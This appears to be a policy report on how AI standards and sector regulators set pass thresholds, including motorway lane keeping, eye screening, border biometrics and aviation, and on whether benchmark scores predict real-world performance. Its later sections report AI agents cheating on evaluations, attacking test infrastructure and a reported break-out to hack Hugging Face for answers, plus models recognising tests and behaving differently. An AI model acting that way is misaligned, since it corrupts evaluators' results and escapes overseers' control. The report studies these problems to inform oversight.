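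Under this clause, a provider must decide what counts as a pass before it runs a test. The provider sets the limits itself, and they need not be numbers. It also does not have to use a particular technical standard, as long as it can justify its own method. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI-based fall detectors and uses a method it developed internally, after an in-depth assessment of the risks.

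The draft also lets a provider describe future updates in advance, along with the data, test methods and limits it will use to approve them. This could suit a network retrained every month, since an assessor could examine one procedure instead of twelve decisions a year. Consulting the people a system affects is optional. The draft calls it essential to consult workers about recruitment software, but only in an example attached to a recommendation.

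A provider would use the companion standard on risk management to work out what its limits should be. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the May 2026 draft of EN 18228, defines risk by the probability of harm and its severity. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them and judges whether what remains is acceptable. According to its scope, the document requires objective criteria for that judgement "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

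Suppose the maker of the fall detectors has 10,000 customers who each fall once a year, and one missed fall in 50 leads to serious harm because help comes too late. If the detector misses 5% of falls, 500 go unnoticed and 10 customers suffer serious harm each year. If the maker decides that 2 such cases a year are acceptable, the detector may miss at most 1%. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300 test falls without a miss. An assessor could check every step of this calculation except the decision that 2 cases a year are acceptable.

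The provider must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art when making that choice. The draft defines this as accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. If comparable detectors on the market miss 1% of falls, an assessor has grounds to question a maker who accepts 5%. A new kind of product may have nothing to be compared with. The rules could still change, as the German public enquiry on the draft closed only on 11 November 2026, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

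### Language models

Text is harder to fit into this scheme than images or sensor readings. ISO/IEC 24029-2 lets a provider describe a domain of texts by their maximum length, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, most of them nonsense. Tasks such as describing a picture also have many acceptable answers. CEN-CENELEC's computer-vision draft notes that evaluators must then allow for differences in wording while still checking the facts. ISO/IEC 23282 covers metrics for language tasks.

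Public institutes have also started to offer guidance. In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, the guide to automated benchmark tests that the Princeton researchers commented on. An international network of government AI institutes followed with a best-practice document in July. Such guidance can make test results easier to compare, but it is voluntary.

### The case for shared methods and sector thresholds

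Bisconti and Galisai's division of labour between horizontal and sector standards is one defence against the criticism that standards without thresholds are vague. A 1% miss rate might be acceptable for a fall detector, needlessly strict for software that sorts holiday photographs and far too lax for a car's emergency brake. Any single figure a committee chose would be wrong for at least two of the three, but the committee can define recall once for all of them and specify how to test it in poor light and what records to keep.

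The division also saves work, because a laboratory that has learned to run a robustness test on one kind of product can run it on another. Quality management already works this way in part, since the draft of EN 18286 lets medical device makers build its requirements into the quality system they run under ISO 13485, their sector's standard.

In this scheme, a sector profile adopts the shared method and specifies the details it leaves open. For fall detectors, it might require annual tests of falls from a bed, from a chair and while walking, in both daylight and near darkness, with at most 1% of falls missed. The people who write it would need medical evidence about the consequences of a missed fall, which a general AI committee is unlikely to have.

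The argument depends on someone writing the profiles. The original scope of EN 18229 included a method for adapting its requirements to particular domains. StandICT.eu's summary of the new Part 4, on accuracy, mentions only terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". The text may still include the adaptation method, but a provider cannot count on it. Where no profile exists, the provider decides for itself what the standard leaves open, and for hiring software it can also declare its own conformity.

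Some of the missing numbers do not depend on the sector. A horizontal standard could require every provider to show with 95% confidence that its system meets the chosen threshold, to count inconclusive proofs as failures, and to report how many versions it tested before one passed. JTC 21 could still write these requirements into Parts 4 and 5.

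## The case for numbers set sector by sector

A regulator responsible for one use of AI can often supply the number that a horizontal standard leaves open. A road-safety authority knows how quickly drivers brake, and a health agency knows what happens to patients whose disease goes unnoticed. Both can compare an AI system with the people who do the job now. Once a rule sets a threshold, a tester can check whether a system meets it without arguing about what an "appropriate" level of accuracy means.

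Regulators have tried to set sector-specific numbers for motorway driving, eye screening, border control and aviation, with mixed results. The law contains figures for motorway driving and border control. For eye screening, the figures are specific to each product's clinical trial, and aviation authorities have so far set no general score for machine learning.

### Motorway driving: a limit in seconds

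*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which a car steers, accelerates and brakes within its lane for long periods without driver input. It has been in force since January 2021. The system is for roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

While active, the system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex makes "preventable" testable with a model of a competent and careful human driver. A crash is preventable if that driver could have avoided it. When another car cuts in, the modelled driver notices once that car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

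The regulation also contains a direct rule for cut-ins. The automated car must avoid a collision whenever

*T* > *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

Here *v* is the difference in speed between the two cars, and *T* is the time to collision, which is the gap between them divided by *v*. *T* is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane marking. The rule applies only if the other car is slower and holds its speed, and if its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before that moment.

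The right-hand side is the stopping distance from the braking proof for the invented car, divided by *v* to give a time. It assumes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, and the 0.35 seconds corresponds to the delay before the brakes act.

For example, if an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and another pulls in ahead at 64 km/h, the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The limit is then 0.83 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. The automated car must avoid the collision if the gap is 13 metres. If the gap is only 10 metres, it must still act to reduce the risk, but the rule does not require it to avoid the collision.

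This is slightly more than the regulation's modelled human driver can do. At the same closing speed, that driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a crash after noticing the other car's movement. In the hardest case the rule covers, the gap is about 19 metres when that movement becomes visible, so the modelled driver would hit the other car in a case where the automated car is required not to. According to the annex, an automated system may be able to prevent some crashes that a person could not.

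The formula's form comes from physics, but governments negotiated its constants. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157*, an archive of the negotiating papers, dates the main drafts to February 2020. It also records that Germany presented its reasons for the cut-in requirement at that month's session, when the working party was still discussing the terms of the formula.

Before a national authority approves a type of car, a technical service audits the manufacturer's safety approach and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The authority then normally checks production every two years. Approval shows that the type of car met the requirements, but not how often the approved cars crash.

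The numbers have been harder to extend to higher speeds. The original version limited the system to 60 km/h. Since January 2023, the system may operate at up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place. The cut-in formula still works because it depends only on the difference in speed. But the fixed table of following distances ends at 60 km/h, and national traffic rules apply above that. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must also avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who walks across its path, but at higher speeds it needs only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

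### Driverless cars: a safety case instead of a number

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for cars that drive themselves with no human ready to take over (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell, instead of a single "bright-line performance metric", according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

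According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must run a safety management system, test the car in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and document the safety case. After the car goes on sale, the manufacturer must monitor it and report on its safety. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

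The wider task probably explains the change. Regulation No. 157 covers three critical situations on a motorway: another car cuts in, the car ahead suddenly leaves the lane, or the car ahead brakes hard. A driverless taxi in a city also meets cyclists, roadworks and police officers giving hand signals. Nobody can list all the situations that matter there, let alone write a formula for each.

The new rules are therefore mostly management-based, but numbers can still support parts of a safety case. A manufacturer could use the cut-in formula to support one claim and crash rates, such as those from Waymo's robotaxi mileage, to support another. Monitoring could also provide data for setting thresholds later. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework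 rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

### Eye screening: goals for each trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, often before the patient notices anything, and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that looks for this damage in photographs of the eye without needing a specialist to review them. The result is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to screen again in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

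The two main metrics are sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the software detects, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the software clears. Before the trial, the investigators set goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. They compared the software's results with the judgement of expert readers at a centre that grades retinal photographs.

The University of Iowa (2018) reports that the software detected 87% of the 198 participants with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it, or 90%. It gave no result for another 33 of the 852 people whom the experts had graded. A rule based only on sensitivity and specificity would leave out those 33, so a regulator also needs a limit on how often the software gives no result.

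Both rates were above their goals, but the margin for sensitivity was small. With 198 patients, the lower 95% limit for a sensitivity of 87% is about 83%. With a threshold of 85%, IDx-DR would therefore have failed the stricter test for the discharge letters, which requires the lower limit to reach the threshold.

A regulator can use these percentages to estimate how the software's errors would affect patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients at a clinic have the disease, the software will miss about 13 of them and send about 95 healthy people to a specialist. The 13 may lose sight that treatment could have saved, while most of the 95 will spend an afternoon at an unnecessary appointment. A health agency can weigh these harms against each other and against the number of patients who would otherwise get no screening.

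IDx-DR was the first device of its kind, so the FDA created a new category for it. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* names the category "retinal diagnostic software device" and places it in the middle of three risk classes. Makers of later devices in this category must meet its special controls, which require them to test the software clinically under the expected conditions of use, report sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, measure how much the results vary between users and cameras, and train users. The label must summarise the clinical testing and describe the patients and the clinical setting, as FDA's *K203629* (2021) sets out for a later version of IDx-DR.

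The special controls specify metrics but no minimum scores, so each product can have its own goals. Innolitics' *K221183* (2022), an entry in a database of FDA decisions, covers a competing device, AEYE-DS. The device's goals were a sensitivity above 82% and a specificity above 87%, almost the reverse of the goals for IDx-DR. It achieved 92.98% sensitivity and 91.36% specificity.

Even a goal set in advance may not be a strict minimum. According to another summary of the same decision, by Innolitics, specificity with two images per eye fell slightly below its goal. The maker argued that this "does not involve any risks", because sensitivity was high and the software would not miss sick patients. The FDA cleared the device. The argument is reasonable for a small shortfall, but unnecessary referrals take up appointments that other patients need.

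An updated product may be compared with its predecessor. Innolitics' *K213037* (2022) describes how the maker of IDx-DR tested version 2.3 on images from the original trial, with a sensitivity of 87.69% and a specificity of 90.07%. Reusing those images adds no evidence about new patients or newer cameras.

Like the draft of EN 18286, FDA guidance from December 2024 lets a maker plan updates in advance, with tests and limits for each. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can release those updates without a new application. The guidance applies to many kinds of device, so the numbers again come from each product's plan.

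### Border control: error limits in EU law

The EU's Entry/Exit System records when non-EU visitors on short stays cross the external border, and uses their faces and fingerprints to check who they are. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019) sets the limits on the system's errors.

| Check | Wrong matches fixed at | Missed matches must stay below |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints against the traveller's own record | 0.05% | 0.5% |
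| Face against the traveller's own record | 0.05% | 1% |
| Fingerprints against all records | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Face and fingerprints against all records | 0.1% | 1% |

Each limit needs two figures, one for false matches and one for missed matches, because reducing one error tends to increase the other. The software calculates how similar two faces are and declares a match above a cut-off. A higher cut-off stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine travellers. Software that accepted everyone would never miss a match, so a limit on missed matches alone would not keep impostors out.

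At these limits, face recognition could fail to recognise up to 10,000 of every million genuine travellers and accept up to 500 of every million impostors. The first error is more common but easier to correct, because a border officer can compare the traveller with the passport, whereas an officer who sees a match has less reason to check.

Compliance is unusually easy to measure. eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the system, must measure accuracy at least once a month, using a representative sample of real border crossings. The software counts wrong matches by searching every record except the traveller's own, so any match must be wrong. It counts missed matches by putting that record back and checking whether the search finds it. By the rule of three, about 6,000 independent comparisons with no wrong match would support a rate below 0.05%, and a computer can run that many in moments.

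The measurement's one weak point is that when a face does not match the record, the software cannot always distinguish a missed match from a real impostor. The European Commission therefore describes the number of genuine comparisons as "assumed".

The decision gives no calculation for the 0.5% or 1% limit, and its monitoring rules do not specify what happens if a country exceeds a limit. It also sets one limit for all travellers, so the average error rate could satisfy the law while the rate for one group is much higher. EU countries began using the system in October 2025. FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, warns that errors will never reach zero and that even a very small rate affects many people in a system with hundreds of millions of records.

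NIST's face recognition evaluations measure the same pairs of rates. As in its AITE programme, NIST runs the software on data that the developers have never seen. It fixes the rate of wrong matches and reports how many genuine matches each program misses, both for comparisons with one record and for searches of many. In 2019 NIST compared demographic groups and found that the rate of wrong matches often differed between them by a factor of 10 to 100, depending on the program. A separate limit for each large group of travellers would deal with this, provided eu-LISA could collect the data lawfully.

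A good NIST score can help a government choose software, but it cannot show that the Entry/Exit System meets its limits, because NIST tests the software on NIST's own images. eu-LISA's sample also reflects the camera, the lighting and the queue at a particular border post.

### Aviation: levels of rigour instead of error rates

Aviation has a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, but Butler and Finelli showed that testing cannot establish that software meets it. Aviation authorities therefore assign software a level of rigour, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. The higher the level, the more evidence a maker must produce about how it developed and checked the program.

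The main standard for this evidence is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) both accept. A supplement, DO-333 (RTCA's *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, 2011), covers how makers can use formal methods. According to NASA, the supplement lets a maker get credit for a proof without first justifying proof as an alternative method.

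A proof that a function always keeps a flap between 0 and 40 degrees could replace some of the function's unit tests, which check one piece of a program at a time. *Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, 2013) reports that Airbus and Dassault Aviation have used formal verification as a cost-effective alternative to some testing. Airbus uses formal analysis to calculate the longest time a program can take and the most memory its function calls can use. Moy and several co-authors work for these companies or for suppliers of verification tools, so their judgement on cost is not independent.

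Engineers also use tests to record which parts of the code have been run. A part that no test reaches may be unnecessary or may point to a missing requirement. A proof does not run the code, so DO-333 adds objectives for makers who replace unit tests with proofs. According to Military Embedded Systems, makers can meet these objectives with a combination of formal verification and reviews. They must still test the program on the hardware that will fly.

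Neural networks do not fit this system well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that engineers cannot trace each requirement to a particular part of a trained network. The coverage check also becomes meaningless, because a single test can run every part of the network. Proofs about small networks such as ACAS Xu can establish particular properties, but they do not supply the missing requirements.

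A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is drafting a machine learning standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. It covers data, training, checking the trained model and transferring it to aircraft hardware. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives 31 December 2026 as the target. The first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B.

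Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a disagreement over what the evidence should be. The FAA worries that the draft emphasises the development process over the finished model. It wants makers to set requirements for measurable characteristics, including the model's expected error, the confidence in its output and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. Makers would then have to show that the model on the aircraft meets them. This is closer to a performance-based rule, although the maker would still propose the figures for each system.

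The FAA has already accepted a method of showing compliance for one neural network. Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation of the best cruising altitude with a small network that advises the pilot. Collins and the FAA chose this function as a trial because the pilot makes the decision and a failure would have little effect, which puts it at level D. Collins described the network's operating domain, training data and test results. The case shows that the existing process can handle a simple advisory network, but it provides little evidence about a network that flies the aircraft.

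EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. EASA (2026) sorts systems by how much they leave people to do, from software that assists a person to advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The proposal covers assistance and cooperation between people and AI. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

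EASA's guidance tells makers to choose suitable metrics, test the model on independent data and quantify how much worse it may perform on new inputs. The guidance sets no general pass mark. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning in components at level A or B.

### When a sector can name a number

| Use | Narrow task | Baseline | What the rule fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Avoid a car that cuts in | A model of a careful driver | A time to collision |
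| Eye screening | Detect more than mild disease | Expert readers | The metrics, with goals for each trial |
| Border control | Match a traveller to a record | The traveller's confirmed identity | Two error rates for each check |
| Altitude advice | Suggest a cruising altitude | The calculation it replaced | A level of rigour and a method of compliance |

In each case the task is narrow enough for a tester to say what counts as an error. UN regulators wrote a formula for responding to a car that cuts in on a motorway, then turned to a safety case when the task grew to include all driving. A whole sector, such as driving or medicine, is therefore too broad for a single threshold, and a regulator has to divide it into tasks first.

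The sectors also had a baseline to compare the system with. A baseline does not have to be a person, and it can be imperfect. Expert readers sometimes disagree about a photograph, but doctors already rely on their judgement, so a maker cannot easily dispute it. No such baseline exists yet for the most ambitious uses of AI in aviation.

Finally, someone can observe the harm, or an error closely tied to it. A collision is obvious, and a later examination can reveal eye disease that the software missed. Hiring software does not meet this condition. Its task sounds narrow, but recruiters disagree about who the best applicant is, and an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. A labour regulator could still limit differences in selection rates between groups, or errors in reading CVs, but neither figure would show whether the software picks the right people.

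These conditions limit how many of the sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai propose can contain a meaningful threshold. Fall detectors and emergency brakes are more likely to meet them than software that ranks applicants. For a general-purpose model, a regulator could set numbers for particular uses, such as the medication list in a discharge letter, and apply other kinds of rule to the rest.

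## Do benchmark scores predict performance in real use?

Several research teams have measured what happened when people used AI systems with known test scores, or when experienced professionals judged the systems' work. In software development and medical advice, results were much worse than expected from the scores. In breast screening, software that had scored well in tests helped doctors find more cancers. Much of the difference comes from how closely the test matched the job.

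### Code that passes its tests

Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified is to fix a real bug in a public software project, and a program checks the AI system's fix by running the project's own tests. The benchmark is more realistic than earlier ones, but Epoch AI points out that it mainly measures how well systems fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the independent evaluator METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 repairs by five AI models, including 265 repairs that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a repair.

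The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. This time they accepted only 68%, so some of their rejections were a matter of taste. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the tests. The adjusted scores were on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points). Some rejected repairs ignored the project's coding style, while others broke another part of the program or didn't fix the bug at all. The maintainers reviewed 61 test-passing repairs from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 60 from Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality, which a buyer comparing only the test results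 would have missed.

Failing the tests was much better evidence than passing them. METR also had maintainers review 31 failed repairs, covering 27 bugs, and found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real projects can be too strict, because developers wrote them to check one particular change. This seems to have been rare in METR's three projects.

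The models had one attempt at each repair, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems and does not treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be different today. METR also found signs that maintainers' verdicts were improving more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not statistically significant when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

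### Developers working with AI

METR has also measured whether AI tools save developers time. In the first half of 2025, 16 experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers had expected AI to make them faster. At the time, the leading models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

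The second round began in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

METR considers the second round unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30–50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

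These problems probably hide part of the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but 12% on tasks where the developer had expected AI to save substantial time. Developers were most likely to withhold those tasks from the experiment. METR believes that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

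The first trial shows that a tool can score well on isolated repairs without speeding up experts in projects they know well. It does not show the benchmark was wrong, since SWE-bench Verified never measured time saved. The second trial suggests that a regulator who wants a comparison with unaided work should arrange it before a tool becomes popular, while people are still willing to work without it.

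### Medical advice for the public

The gap was wider in a randomised trial led from the University of Oxford. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, 2026). Bean also led the review of 445 benchmark papers.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three groups of participants could each consult a different language model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

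The researchers also tested the models without human participants, in one setup by giving the models the whole scenario and in another by having another language model play the patient.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

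People using a language model were no better than the control group at choosing a response, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high.

Much of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, well below their rate when given the whole scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user's first message left out information the model needed. In an extreme case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

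The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of these were correct. Users were not much better than chance at picking out the correct ones.

Exam results did not predict this. The researchers selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually reached the 60% needed to pass, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it had a success rate below 20%. The simulated patients were hardly more useful as predictors, since their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

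The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are old, and its participants had no real symptoms. Newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect them to score higher on exams, but say it is unclear whether people using them will do better. A regulator should therefore not apply the trial's percentages to a current chatbot. The reason for the failure still matters because the exam tests diagnosis from a complete description, while in real use the chatbot has to get that description from a frightened person who does not know which symptoms matter.

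### Breast screening

Breast screening offers evidence on the other side. In *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography*, Rodríguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) found that an AI system read archived breast X-rays about as accurately as the average of 101 radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial then tested a later version of the software in routine screening, with more than 105,000 women randomly assigned to two groups.

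In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, the software first rated the risk, then one radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas marked by the software. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it. They also did 44% fewer readings with the software, and the rate of false alarms hardly changed.

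The software received the same kind of image in the clinic as in the test, and no patient had to describe anything to it. The hospital had also decided in advance what a radiologist would do with each rating, which matters because good software does not always help a doctor. Bean and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists with AI did no better than radiologists without it, and both did worse than the AI alone.

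MASAI shows that one high-scoring product helped in one screening programme, but not whether a product with a higher score would find more cancers. A regulator would need to know that before setting a score threshold.

### When a pass becomes valuable

In these studies, nobody needed a particular score to get a licence. If a regulator makes a score a condition of sale, developers have a reason to raise it, and some ways of raising it do not change performance in real use.

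Answers can leak to a model before or during a test. SWE-bench Verified takes both its bugs and their repairs from public web pages, so a model may have seen the repairs in training. An agent may also find an answer during the test. NIST calls this solution contamination, which means that the agent uses information that the designers did not mean to provide and that would not exist in the situation they want to imitate, such as a published repair for a bug that is still open.

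A maker can also submit many versions and publish the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that, before releasing Llama 4, Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance typically moves each score by 10 points. The highest score will then be about 20 points too high on average, so publishing it alone would be misleading even if every vote were honest.

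Agents can also pass tests by cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules, with or without intent to deceive. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked sometimes tried a forbidden method, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the computer that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the cheating rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was 14.1%.

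A configuration mistake made one of AISI's tests impossible to solve. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, measures cheating on more ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates for several other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The article also describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to look for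 the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Cheating can inflate a score considerably. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks honestly and gets credit for half of the rest by cheating will score 80%. A regulator cannot correct for this by taking the same number of points off every score, because cheating rates vary so much between models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, for example, and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

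Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an automated audit in which Anthropic looked for this in its Claude Mythos 5.2 model. In 43% of the test runs, signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a choice. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction, and cheema wants the company to publish both. Without these estimates, a regulator cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

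An AI agent's ability to recognise that it is being tested is a greater problem for tests of restraint than for tests of skill. The agent might leave private files alone during a test and open them in real use, but it still has to solve the problems in a mathematics test even if it recognises the test.

### What happened with diesel engines

Carmakers have also built cars that behaved differently in tests than on the road. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed nearly 11 million diesel vehicles to cheat on emissions tests, as Klier and Linn recount in *The VW scandal and evolving emissions regulations* (2016). The engines met the limits in the laboratory. On the road they switched to a mode that gave more power and used less fuel, but emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount.

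Makers of truck engines did much the same in the 1990s, as Coglianese and Nash describe in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested engines at specific speeds and torques. The makers programmed their engines to run cleanly under those conditions and to change settings during long drives on the open road. The trucks released more than a million extra tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. In 1998 the makers agreed to pay $83 million. Although American regulators had seen this before, Volkswagen's deception went undiscovered for nearly seven years.

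Coglianese and Nash conclude that a performance-based rule is only as good as its test, and that regulators must keep looking for evasion. In their longer study, *The Law of the Test* (2017), they argue that the main attraction of such rules is that firms can choose how to comply, but that this freedom also lets firms find ways to pass the test without serving the rule's purpose. Banning evasion is not enough by itself. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes that the law already prohibited "defeat devices", the legal term for programming like Volkswagen's.

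The comparison with AI is imperfect, because engineers put the switch in Volkswagen's software deliberately, and an inspector with the code could have found it. A neural network can learn to do better in tests than in use without anyone planning it, because training rewarded whatever passed. No inspector could find this by reading the code, and a ban on deliberate cheating would not cover it. A rule for AI would have to limit the gap between performance in tests and in use, for example by requiring the error rate in use to stay within two percentage points of the rate in the test.

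Someone then has to measure performance in use. Researchers at West Virginia University did this by driving Volkswagen cars with portable emissions monitors on board. The EU has since added an emissions test on public roads to its laboratory test.

### Hidden tests, transcripts and monitoring

Supporters of benchmarks have remedies for most of these problems. Test designers can keep items secret, as Gray Swan and NIST's AITE programme do, or replace them regularly. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) wrote more than a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but the leading models of the time did about as well as before. New items can therefore show whether a model's original score was inflated.

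However, new items do not make a test more realistic. The people in the Oxford trial did badly because of how they and the models communicated, and secret exam questions would not have predicted this any better than public ones. A hidden test also would not have revealed that a code fix ignored a project's coding style.

Evaluators can catch much of the cheating by reading transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. AISI combines an AI monitor with human reviewers and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated the results it publishes. NIST had people confirm every case of successful cheating its tool found, but warns that the tool may have missed others.

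Asking the model is much less reliable. The models in AISI's study described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. Even when a careful review finds cheating, the result may already be unusable. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, so a method that works today may need replacing.

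NIST wants evaluators to develop shared methods for finding and preventing cheating. A regulator could already require makers to keep the transcripts of every official test, count any pass obtained by cheating as a failure, and report how many they found. This would cost little for tests made up of short tasks and much more for tests in which agents work for hours.

The remaining remedy is to monitor the system after release, which does not depend on the test. Waymo's crash records and the monthly accuracy checks at the EU's borders both work this way. But monitoring finds a fault only after people have been exposed to it. It also needs a comparison group, which can disappear quickly, as METR's second trial shows. A hospital could keep one by giving new software to a randomly chosen half of its wards first and comparing them with the rest for a few months.

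### What would settle the question

A benchmark score can stand in for real performance if it predicts results in use for products that weren't used to work out the relationship between the two. METR's review covered five models and the Oxford trial covered three, which is too few to establish this, and for most uses of AI nobody has tried to establish it.

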